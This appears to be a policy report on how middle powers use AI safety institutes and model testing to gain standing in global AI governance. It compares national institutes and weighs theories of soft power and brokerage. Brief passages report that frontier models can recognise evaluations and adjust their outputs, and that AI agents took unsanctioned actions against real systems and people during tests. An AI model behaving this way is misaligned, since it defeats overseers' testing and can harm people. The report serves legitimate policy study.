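# Soft power and AI governance leadership: how middle powers use AI safety institutions to gain standing in global AI policy

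## What are soft power, middle powers and AI safety institutes?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, which affect people everywhere. Since 2023, governments elsewhere have tried to gain a say in how those companies develop and test their models. They have founded public bodies that examine AI systems, hosted international summits, sent experts to the committees that write technical standards, and signed partnerships with one another and with AI companies. Little of this work is binding, but the governments hope that demonstrating competence will get others to listen to them and eventually give them influence over the rules. Political scientists call this kind of influence soft power. They call the countries that rely on it middle powers, a term that is older and much disputed.

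### Soft power

The American political scientist Joseph Nye (1937–2025) introduced the term "soft power" in 1990. The course reader *Session 7* (2026) recounts that he was arguing against predictions of American decline. He thought the usual measures of power left out the attraction that American culture, universities and political ideals held for other societies. Nye's *Soft Power and Higher Education* describes soft power as "getting others to want the outcomes you want" and places it on a spectrum that runs from command to co-option. A country commands when it uses force, sanctions or payments to change what others do. It co-opts when it changes what they want, either by setting the agenda through institutions or by attracting them through its values, culture and policies. Agenda setting can be less gentle than it sounds, since a country may steer a debate so that others never voice certain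 preferences because they think them unrealistic.

Soft power works by changing what people want. *China's Soft and Sharp Power* (Nye, 2018) illustrates this with the difference between persuading you to hand over your wallet, which is soft power, and taking it at gunpoint, when what you think doesn't matter. People often use the term for every use of power short of war, which Nye called a mistake. A threat to shut a company out of a market is hard power, even though it involves no military force. Nye's example was Beijing's threat to restrict access to Chinese customers for an Australian publisher of a book critical of China.

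The distinction matters for AI because market access is the strongest instrument some governments outside the United States and China have. A developer that alters a model to keep selling it in the European Union does so to avoid losing sales, not because it has been won over. It is much closer to Nye's idea of soft power when a developer sends an unreleased model to government testers in London because its own engineers respect them. Real cases will often be mixed. Free testing is worth money to a developer, so it is a little like a payment, and a company may cooperate with voluntary testing partly to avoid compulsory testing.

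Nye traced a country's soft power to its culture, its political values when it lives up to them, and its foreign policies when others see them as legitimate. He did not list technical skill, and a laboratory that tests AI models fits his scheme only loosely, as an institution that helps set an agenda and as a policy that other countries may come to admire.

In *Countering the Authoritarian Challenge*, Nye wrote that soft power alone is rarely sufficient and works best as a "force-multiplier" for other kinds of power. A country that attracts others needs fewer threats and payments. This helps a superpower more than a country with little capacity to threaten or pay others. Soft power also works slowly. Nye's example was the Berlin Wall, which fell after ideas had crossed the Iron Curtain for decades, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months.

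### Middle powers

Scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is. In the nineteenth century, the term described countries between Europe's great powers, according to a policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS (2026). In *Is anyone a middle power?*, Robertson and Carr (2023) trace the modern usage to the end of the Second World War. Canada and Australia wanted a part in post-war decisions, and Canadian officials brought the label into the negotiations for the United Nations. It described states that contributed enough to peace and stability to deserve a recognised role.

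The obvious way to define a middle power is by size. The political scientists Gilley and O'Neil, for example, place middle powers roughly tenth to thirtieth in the world across a range of capabilities. In *Rethinking 'middle powers' as a category of practice*, de Bhal (2023) questions whether dropping one place in a ranking makes a state a different kind of power. People also apply the size criterion inconsistently. Robertson and Carr note that Russia, Brazil and Iran had the 11th, 12th and 18th largest economies in 2022, yet scholars and officials have almost never called them middle powers. Gilley and O'Neil rank Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India as great powers, while other writers list Britain, Germany and India as middle powers.

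In 1993 Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal proposed defining middle powers by their diplomatic behaviour instead. In their approach, which became the most popular, a middle power works through multilateral institutions, pursues its interests by soft power and builds coalitions on particular issues, which CSDS, borrowing Cooper's phrase, calls "niche diplomacy". De Bhal objects that it is hard to think of a state that does none of this. The approach has a further drawback for anyone studying AI. If middle powers are defined partly by their use of soft power, then the claim that they use it is true by definition, and no evidence could test it.

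The remaining way to identify middle powers is by self-description. Australia and Canada claimed the label first, and South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico took it up later. But a state's claim is weak evidence that it is a middle power, and one historian of Canadian diplomacy calls his country's middle-power identity a myth. De Bhal asks how governments use the label rather than which states are middle powers. Looking at Australian and Canadian diplomacy in the 1940s, he concludes that states with no prospect of becoming great powers use the label to set themselves apart from small states, and that its vagueness is part of the appeal.

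On that reading, a state that calls itself a middle power is already bidding for status. Recent politics fits this description fairly well. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used the term as a rallying call in a speech at Davos in January 2026. In April, Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quoted Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, using it for France, Germany and Canada, which she named as partners for Britain. Robertson and Carr examined six self-declared middle powers and would prefer scholars to drop the concept, because it no longer helps to distinguish or interpret these states.

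### The narrower usage in AI policy

Writers on AI now base the term "middle power" on whether a country is home to a frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) use the term for nations with substantial institutions and industry but no capability to develop frontier AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) adds that these countries aim to influence how AI develops even though they cannot compete with the United States and China.

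*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition of an AI middle power. It is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate the creation of models, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. The paper drops an earlier restriction to the most advanced economies, which would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, although both are drafting demanding rules. According to the paper, the twenty jurisdictions do not have comparable standing, but they share the problem of having to govern models that foreign companies build.

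Schwab and colleagues use a threshold from Californian law to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Under that law, a model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates as of 30 July 2026 put both companies below the threshold, so both countries stay in the group. This result is reasonable but fragile, because one larger training run could take France out of the group without any change in its diplomacy, market or laws.

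Britain is harder to classify. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary by Broderick McDonald and two co-authors for the defence think tank RUSI, calls Britain a middle power but also describes London-based Google DeepMind as "the only leading Western frontier lab outside the US". The lab is in Britain but has been American-owned since 2014, when Google bought it for more than $500 million. Chatham House now treats the sale as a cautionary tale about losing control of a promising capability.

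Schwab and colleagues include Britain among their twenty, which makes sense if control is what counts. But their description of the shared problem, companies that a government "cannot license or tax", fits Britain badly because DeepMind's offices and staff are in London, within reach of British law. In practice, the British government has dealt with the company by agreement. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* provides for closer exchange of technical information with Britain's own AI testers. Britain is best treated as a middle power with an unusual advantage, and a country without a similar company may not be able to repeat its successes.

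The older definitions of a middle power classify only states, so they do not cover the European Union. Schwab and colleagues count it as their twentieth jurisdiction, alongside its members France and Germany, and Chatham House also lists it with the middle powers. It belongs in the comparison as a market and a rule-maker. But it can bind companies by law across its member states, and anything it achieves that way is hard power in Nye's sense.

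### Standing and influence

In this report, a country has standing when other governments and companies recognise that its views on AI policy deserve a hearing. It has influence when somebody acts differently because of those views. Invitations, joint statements and praise are evidence of standing. Evidence of influence would be, for example, a developer fixing a weakness it would otherwise have left alone, or a government copying a test it would not have devised itself.

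A country can be widely admired and still have little influence. Nye saw this in polls taken after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. People in most of the nations surveyed still admired American technology, music and films, but large majorities disliked America's growing influence in their country. In a passage reprinted in *Session 7*, he wrote that soft power "depends on willing receivers". The first self-declared middle powers had a similar experience. According to Robertson and Carr, Canada and Australia failed to win representation on the United Nations Security Council, but their campaign gave them an identity that scholars and diplomats continued to honour for decades.

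A regulator can also influence a company that doesn't respect its judgement, because the company may obey for fear of losing a market.

Governments have reasons to blur the difference between standing and influence, since standing is easier to display. Kendall told reporters in April 2026 that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from Britain's AI testers, who had just shown that a new model from the American developer Anthropic could exploit security weaknesses. If she was right, that is good evidence of standing. It is harder to establish whether any of those countries, or Anthropic, acted differently as a result.

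### AI safety institutes and evaluations

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI for a government. The testers Kendall had in mind work for the first one, which Britain founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. "The UK institute" here refers to it under both names. The institute later wrote that there had been "no playbook" for such a body. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

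UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from February 2024, describes the institute's work as testing advanced models before and after release, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Testing before release depends on pre-release access, which is a developer's permission for outsiders to examine an unreleased model.

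The institute is not a regulator, as the British technology trade association techUK (2024) stressed when the approach came out. Its tests serve as early warnings and do not certify a model as safe or unsafe, and the developer still decides whether to release it. Other countries have mostly followed the same design. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have an AI safety institute or equivalent, and among these only the EU's AI Office has powers to act on evaluation findings. A typical institute therefore has to rely on persuasion, which is why the idea of soft power suits it.

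An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In 2024 UK AISI published results for five language models already in public use. It tested whether the models could help someone mount a cyber-attack, whether they had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, and whether they could act as "agents", carrying out sequences of actions on their own, in ways that people might find hard to control. It also tested whether users could get round the models' safeguards with "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse.

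Other forms of evaluation include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help. Schwab and colleagues distinguish all of these from verification, which means checking whether claims about a model are true. Audits and certificates are forms of verification.

UK AISI has called evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science". A test may find no danger only because the testers did not question the model in the right way. An institute's standing therefore depends on work that outsiders, including most governments, struggle to judge.

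### Timeline, 2023–2026

- **November 2023:** Britain hosts a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turns its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.
- **February 2024:** The UK institute publishes its approach to evaluations.
- **April 2024:** The British and American institutes agree to test models jointly, and the UK institute releases its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.
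- **July 2024:** The EU publishes its AI Act, with duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- **November 2024:** National institutes form an international network.
- **January 2025:** South Korea enacts a framework law on AI.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris; Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- **December 2025:** The institutes' network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
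- **January 2026:** Carney calls on middle powers to unite in his speech at Davos.
- **April 2026:** The UK institute evaluates Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Kendall announces work with other middle powers on AI security.
- **July 2026:** The UK institute and two frontier developers disclose that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests.

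## How could testing AI models win a country influence?

An institute that cannot compel developers to act must meet several conditions before its tests can influence anyone. Its government has to pay for expertise, and developers have to let its experts examine their models. The experts must then learn something that others cannot, and other governments and companies must rely on their findings. If that happens, the country gains standing: it receives invitations, others imitate it, and it has a say over the agenda. That standing may then lead to influence.

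### The causal chain

| Link | What must hold | What would show that it holds | How it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The government can hire people who could work for a frontier developer | Staff who have built or attacked advanced models | Developers hire them back, or ministers cut the budget |
| Access | Developers gain from outside testing, or fear something worse | Tests of unreleased models, with enough time and depth to find problems | A developer refuses, delays or allows only shallow tests |
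| Knowledge | Tests reveal what a model can really do | Findings that the developer had missed, or that later events confirm | The model behaves differently under test |
| Reliance | Others lack testers of their own and trust these ones | Governments and companies use the findings as grounds for decisions | They build their own institutes, or suspect bias |
| Standing | Those who use the findings also want the country's advice | Invitations, copied methods, agenda items that the country proposed | Hosts invite the country out of courtesy and ignore it |
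| Influence | Decision-makers can act on the advice and have reason to | A decision that changed, with no better explanation | Commercial or strategic interests outweigh the advice |

In a chain of six links, modest doubts about each link add up. If, for illustration, each link had an 80% chance of holding, independent of the others, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time (0.8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.26). Real links affect one another, so the true odds could be better or worse. For instance, a respected institute finds it easier to recruit, and good recruits make developers more willing to cooperate.

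Britain's experience shows this last effect. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, the UK institute hired from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, which helped to build trust with the companies. It now has access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, who compared the early institutes, thought that being part of a government gave testers more leverage over reluctant companies, according to a summary of their work in Iyer (2024), *From Safety to Innovation*.

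Access to models is still the most fragile part of this process, because developers control it. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), companies can withdraw from British testing whenever they like, and no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when one refuses. Outsiders can therefore count completed tests but not refused requests. The prospect of a law may keep companies cooperative. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation.

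Access also varies in depth. Developers generally let outside evaluators question a model and read its answers, but do not show them its training data, algorithms or weights (the numbers that training produces), as Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, at a time when governments increasingly treat access as a matter of national security.

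Even with generous access, testers may not learn much about a model. Frontier models can recognise an evaluation with up to 80% accuracy and adjust their outputs, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. But some behaviour appears only when someone runs the models under demanding conditions, such as the unsanctioned actions by AI agents that the UK institute disclosed in July 2026. Schwab and colleagues report nineteen of these actions across ten evaluation runs.

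Other governments can be interested in a country's AI testing without relying on it. The New York Times wrote in May 2026 that the UK institute's work was "becoming a blueprint for other governments", as quoted in Tom Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. In May and June, UK AISI announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart and a joint statement with Germany. These are good signs of standing, but governments that share research with the UK may not base decisions on British findings. They can also stop needing help once they can test models themselves. The US centre has pre-release access to models from five major developers and has run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, so Washington can consult its own testers.

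An institute also relies on good relations with developers for access to their models, but Iyer reports fears that those relations will compromise its independence.

An institute can partly make up for its lack of legal powers if others rely on its tests. Schwab and colleagues describe a process that practitioners call "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. For example, if a bank refused to buy any model that a recognised institute had not tested, the developer would have a commercial reason to cooperate even though no law required it.

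### Expert authority, norm promotion and brokerage

People who expect testing to bring influence often run together three different routes to it: expert authority, the promotion of norms, and brokerage.

The political scientist Peter Haas set out the theory of expert authority in *Introduction* (1992). Officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their country's interests are, let alone how to pursue them. They turn, often after a crisis, to people who can explain the problem's causes and likely consequences. Haas called a network of such people an "epistemic community". Its members have recognised expertise and share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a project of applying their knowledge to policy. They may tell a government what its interests are, or describe the problem in a way that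 lets officials work them out for themselves. Their influence lasts longer if they gain power inside ministries and international secretariats.

AI evaluators fit this description only partly. Many share a concern about dangerous capabilities, but their science is too young to have settled standards of evidence. That matters because, as Haas warned, politics tends to settle an issue when experts split into factions. Leaders may also consult experts just to justify what they already want to do. Haas also concluded from earlier studies that the distribution of power among states strongly affects how far they follow expert networks.

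A further problem for a government hoping to gain standing is that an epistemic community does not belong to the country that pays its members. Researchers paid by Britain could persuade US officials of something without making them more interested in Britain's views. The theory has also been tested less than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases.

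Promoting a norm means persuading states that some kind of conduct is right or proper. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, two American political scientists, described in 1998 how this happens. Campaigners first win over a critical mass of states. After that tipping point, other states imitate the early adopters because they feel pressure to conform, want legitimacy or have leaders who care about their reputation. Eventually people take the norm for granted, although many norms never get that far. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to reach twenty states, then reached about 48 more in the next twenty years. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted it well before Britain and the United States, which is encouraging for countries that are not great powers.

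The equivalent norm for AI might be that developers let a public body test powerful models before release. A country can promote this norm without being the best tester if it has a good argument and a platform, such as a summit. But the number of states that endorse the norm could be a misleading measure of its effect. Each state that adopted women's suffrage gave the vote to its own women, whereas a hundred states could endorse pre-release testing without affecting any frontier model if the developers were all based elsewhere.

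A broker gains from its position between others. *Network Brokerage*, a review of management research, defines a broker as an actor that links two or more otherwise disconnected actors. Hafner-Burton, Kahler and Montgomery (2009) show in *Network Analysis for International Relations* that this differs from being well connected. In their sample network of five states, France has the strongest ties overall, but China is the only state with a "betweenness" score above zero. Betweenness measures how many of the shortest paths between other members run through a given member. Iran and North Korea can reach the United States and France only through China, which would lose that advantage if they had direct ties.

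Whether a country benefits from being imitated therefore depends on its route to influence. A country promoting a norm wants as many others as possible to adopt it, and one offering expertise usually loses little when others copy its methods. A country acting as a broker, however, is valuable only while others cannot do the same job. In June 2026 UK AISI released more of its evaluation software for anyone to use. That makes sense if Britain seeks influence through expertise or norms, but it does not help make Britain indispensable as a broker.

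### Tran's theory of brokerage

Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics argues that the obscurity of AI systems is what gives middle powers their opening. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls the countries concerned "technological swing states". They have technical capacity and some freedom of manoeuvre between the United States and China, but they cannot impose rules on everyone else. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

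1. Advanced AI systems are opaque and will remain so.
2. Oversight therefore depends on certification, audits and disclosure, and authority passes to whoever controls the institutions that carry these out.
3. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments.
4. Some countries between them have institutions that both sides trust.
5. Those countries can certify, mediate and translate between the two powers, and so gain influence.

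Tran expects AI systems to remain opaque because even someone with full access to a model's weights may be unable to tell why it produced a particular answer, and because both companies and governments benefit from secrecy. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. This opacity hinders a middle power's testers as much as anyone else's.

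Some agreements could be verified without looking inside a model. Checking a limit on the size of training runs, for example, would mostly involve monitoring chips and electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for verification technology that does not yet exist.

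Tran compares AI with medicines. Drug regulators did not need a full explanation of how a drug worked, because they could rely on clinical trials, phased approval and monitoring after sale. This is a persuasive account of how to govern something that nobody fully understands. But drug regulators can keep a product off the market, and most AI safety institutes cannot, so the comparison is a better argument for legal powers than for soft power.

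States may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). This creates a demand for verification, but a third country will not necessarily meet it. States have long monitored arms agreements with their own satellites and electronic surveillance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would also verify compliance independently of each other, and would be the initial members of the governing council.

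New technology could make a go-between even less necessary. Harack describes "privacy-preserving" methods in which one side runs agreed code on its secret data and the other sees only the result, with proof that the right code ran on the right data. The UK institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this. Harack doubts that today's hardware would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, and suggests adding a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

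A middle power might still design the tools or host the data centre. Milton, who runs a British company in this field and declares an interest, estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work on AI verification full-time. If Milton is right, even a small national programme could lead the field. But the country would gain influence by supplying equipment that both powers could check, and neither would have to accept its verdict.

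Tran's argument is weakest on trust, because a great power would have to take a third country's word on a matter of national security, and neutrality may not be enough to persuade it. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) uses game theory to work out when the parties to a dispute will believe a mediator. A mediator who only wants to prevent war has an incentive to tell one side to give way because its opponent is willing to fight, even when the opponent is not, so that side has little reason to believe the mediator. The same advice is more convincing from a friend who would like that side to do well. By this logic, Washington might believe London, Beijing probably would not, and a strictly neutral country might convince neither.

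Kydd's model is about "cheap talk", statements that a speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check. A verifier can do better by producing evidence that the parties can check for themselves, as Norway did during the Cold War. In the late 1960s it agreed with the United States to build NORSAR, a large array of seismometers for detecting underground nuclear tests. The Oslo peace research institute PRIO recounts that the Americans paid for the array. They wanted to detect Soviet tests, and they could also presume that the Soviets would miss any American test that NORSAR missed. When the Cold War ended, a comparison with American and Soviet records showed that NORSAR had registered all the tests.

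Norway's seismic data was valuable because the country had a good location and its measurements turned out to be right. That value did not depend on neutrality, since Norway was a member of NATO. Norway also needed nobody's permission to collect the data, because seismic waves cross borders. An AI institute, by contrast, learns nothing about an unreleased model unless the developer, or the developer's government, gives it access.

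Rival powers may have good reasons not to let each other inspect their data centres or test their models. Inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security systems, and testing could reveal properties of a model that help a rival, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out. A great power might therefore prefer inspectors from a third country, but only if it was sure that they would not share what they saw. China would have reason to doubt this of inspectors from any close American ally.

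Tran's case studies do not settle whether testing AI models can win a country influence. South Korea's leverage comes from its chip industry, which makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips and helped it win American waivers for Korean factories in China. India used its G20 summit in 2023 to move the discussion of AI towards development, which is closer to promoting a norm than to testing models. Singapore comes closest to fitting the theory because its governance frameworks are widely used. But neither Washington nor Beijing accepted another country's finding about its rival's AI in any of the three cases. Tran does not claim to offer a fully specified causal theory, and the paper is more useful as an explanation of why a trusted verifier could become valuable than as evidence that one exists.

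### A hypothetical comparison: staff or access?

In an invented example, Country A employs 200 capable testers, but no developer will show them an unreleased model. Country B employs 30, and a frontier developer gives them a new model three weeks before launch. By launch day, B's testers have put in 90 person-weeks on the model and A's have put in none. B's testers find a way around the model's safeguards, and the developer fixes the flaw before launch. B's agreement with the developer prevents B from publishing the details.

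A's testers start on launch day with the public version. After two weeks they have done 400 person-weeks of testing, more than four times B's total, and have found three more weaknesses. They publish everything, and institutes elsewhere begin to use their methods. The developer fixes these weaknesses too, but by then attackers have had access to the model for two weeks.

B had more influence over the model at launch. A probably gained more standing, since other governments could see its work and copy it. Other circumstances would change this result. If the developer sold the model only to selected customers, A might never test it at all. If the developer published the weights, A could examine the model in depth, and B's only advantage would be having tested it earlier. If the developer ended B's access because of a critical report, B would have all of A's disadvantages, as well as 170 fewer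 people.

### Measuring standing

A government that adopts another's test has probably looked at it closely, so copied methods are a fairly good, though not conclusive, sign of standing. Iyer reports that Japan modelled its AI guidelines on a risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Japan may have admired the framework, but it also had reasons to stay compatible with an ally and large trading partner. Citations are easier to count but are weaker evidence, because officials can cite experts to support decisions they have already made. A citation is stronger evidence when the official previously favoured a different position.

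Secretariats and chairs are harder to win, and the nuclear test ban shows how much influence they bring. Sweden submitted two working papers on the subject to the disarmament conference in Geneva in March 1976. That July the conference set up a group of scientific experts to study monitoring, though many other delegations had also supported the idea, as Console recounts in *The GSE Story*. Ola Dahlman of Sweden's defence research institute chaired the group from 1982 to 1996, then led the work on verification at the treaty's preparatory commission until 2006, according to a biography from the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank. Norway also kept contributing, and in the 1980s it presented a new, smaller seismic array to the Conference on Disarmament. Both countries had plenty of standing, but the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has never entered into force because the United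 States and China, among others, have not ratified it.

A changed decision is the best evidence of influence and the hardest to obtain. An observer would need to know what a developer or government had planned before it saw an institute's finding, what it did afterwards, and whether something else, such as the developer's own tests, explains the difference. Confidentiality usually hides at least part of this. Developers and institutes also have a motive to exaggerate, since saying that testing improved a model makes the developer look responsible and the institute effective.

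National AI rankings are a poor substitute for any of these indicators. They mostly score what a country has, such as research, investment and skilled workers, whereas standing depends on how others treat it. Tran notes that Singapore was in the top ten of Stanford University's AI Vibrancy ranking from 2019 to 2023, but the ranking does not measure whether foreign officials ask for Singapore's advice. A country's rank in a network can also differ greatly from its rank by size. Hafner-Burton, Kahler and Montgomery point out that the United States is only a middling power in the network of preferential trade agreements, where European states rank higher. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also warns against judging influence by economic scale or military spending, but looks for middle powers' leverage in supply chains rather than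 testing.

Counting a country's laws and policies can miss the influence it gains from testing AI models. Stanford's AI Index tracks the passage of AI bills only in G20 states, which leaves out nine of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. The OECD's policy database is broader, with 89 state profiles, but it often lists a country's policies without showing whom they bind or what legal force they have. A small country could write a test that every other institute used and still rank low on all of these counts.

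## Why did governments set up safety institutes, and how do the institutes compare?

Britain and the United States founded the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest called these three the "first wave" in their 2024 comparison. According to Iyer's summary, all three were government bodies that focused on safety and relied on technical staff. They did research, helped to develop standards and cooperated with other governments, companies and universities. The study also addressed complaints that a narrow focus on safety sidelined other harms and that the institutes might duplicate existing agencies. Araujo and colleagues thought some overlap was acceptable. They expected later institutes, especially in developing countries, to differ from the first three and perhaps to pay as much attention to AI's benefits as to its dangers.

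Since then, Britain and the United States, which were part of the first wave, have dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, and countries with smaller budgets and different priorities have founded their own institutes.

### The institutes compared

Many of the table's facts about the institutes' founding come from two 2024 surveys, Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* and Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. A dash marks a detail that neither survey gives.

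| Country | Founded | Parent body | Latest budget and staff | Main task | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Taskforce April 2023, institute November 2023 | Science ministry until 2026, then the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Testing frontier models, safety research | None |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | — | Developing test methods and standards | None |
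| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre June 2022, presented as the institute May 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | About A$11 million a year | Testing methods, safe design, checks on AI-made content | None |
| South Korea | Presented May 2024, opened November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | — | Testing and safety research | None |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | Funding and directing safety research | None |
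| France | Evaluation centre July 2024, national institute January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | — | Coordinating evaluation by existing public bodies | None |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry | — | Research shared among universities and other partners | None |
| Australia | Announced November 2025, operational June 2026 | Industry department | A$29.8 million over four years | Testing models, advising regulators | None, but the government plans a regulator |
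| Germany | Decided June 2026, announced August 2026 | Digital and interior ministries | Proposals of €60–75 million a year | Assessing advanced models for the government | None |
| Kenya | Plan announced 2024 | — | — | Taking part in the Network | None |

*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives the British budget and the German details. The British staff figure comes from the annual report of DSIT, the science ministry that ran the institute until this year. Australia's budget comes from *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), a set of ministerial papers released under freedom-of-information law.

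None of these institutes can compel a developer to do anything, so they differ mainly in their funding, their staff and the ministries they answer to. Australia's institute has a budget of about A$7.5 million a year, less than Singapore's, although Australia has more than four times as many people. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, the Sydney law professor Weatherall (2026) puts the British institute's allocation in the 2025 spending review at around A$460 million, some fifteen times Australia's four-year total. OpenAI alone spent far more than that, US$19 billion, on research and development in 2025.

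### Germany, Brazil and Israel

After the Paris summit of February 2025, Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* listed Germany, Brazil and Israel among the countries where a second wave of institutes was emerging. This was premature for Germany. In March 2025, Fox and Leicht were still complaining in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that Germany and Italy were the only Network members not founding institutes.

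Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI safety institute on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the country endorsed the idea in Seoul. The government announced the institute's establishment on 31 August. According to Pralle and colleagues, it began as a "virtual" institution in Berlin that draws on staff of the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. Its permanent legal form, final location and full scope of work are still undecided.

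The evidence for the other two, Brazil and Israel, is much weaker. In Paris, Brazil announced an institute, but Kore and Dhawan describe its focus as environmental applications of AI, which is different from testing frontier models. They give no founding date, ministry or budget for an Israeli institute. On this evidence, neither country should be counted as having an AI safety institute.

### How to infer a motive

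Public statements are weak evidence of why a government founded its institute, because almost any government would say that it wanted AI to be safe, whatever its motive. A government that founded an institute to win favour with the United States is unlikely to say so. The governments that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form a network all gave the same purpose, "to promote the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI", but the Centre for Future Generations observes that each interprets those words for itself.

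Ministers also emphasize different aims on different occasions. When Ayres (2025), Australia's industry minister, announced the country's institute, he spoke of "keeping Australians safe from any malign uses of AI". When he presented its funding to reporters, in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, he began with the government's plan to capture the economic opportunities of AI. He may well have meant both, but neither remark shows which aim would take priority if they conflicted.

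Internal papers are better evidence, because officials write them for a minister who has to make a decision. But Australian officials blacked out parts of the released papers for reasons including cabinet confidentiality and national security, so readers may underestimate how much security concerns mattered.

An institute's share of its government's AI spending shows how much the government values the institute's aims better than the size of its budget does, since a rich country can afford an expensive gesture. Britain's institute is the best funded of its kind, yet DSIT also reports up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies. Size still matters when a budget is small, because a government that spends a few million a year can't be seriously trying to match Britain's testing capacity, even if its ministers say it is.

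The ministry in charge is another clue, because an institute's staff will hear most often from the minister who controls their budget. An industry minister wants investment, while an interior minister wants warning of attacks. But governments often put a new body with the officials who already work on AI and move it later. In July 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science ministry. According to the UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the institute is moving into the same office as a new AI Taskforce, whose purposes include boosting growth and spreading AI through the public sector. The move is evidence of the Burnham government's priorities, but not of why Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in 2023.

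### Seven motives

Diplomatic leadership is the motive most directly related to soft power, and Australia's internal papers document it well. Officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers that announcing the institute would "reaffirm Australia's commitment" to international cooperation as a signatory of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris statements. One of the institute's three objectives is to shape the governance of advanced AI in line with Australia's interests. The institute describes its international work as helping the country remain "informed, credible and connected", which is close to a definition of standing. The best evidence of this motive in Britain is that Sunak's government launched its institute in the same month as the Bletchley summit.

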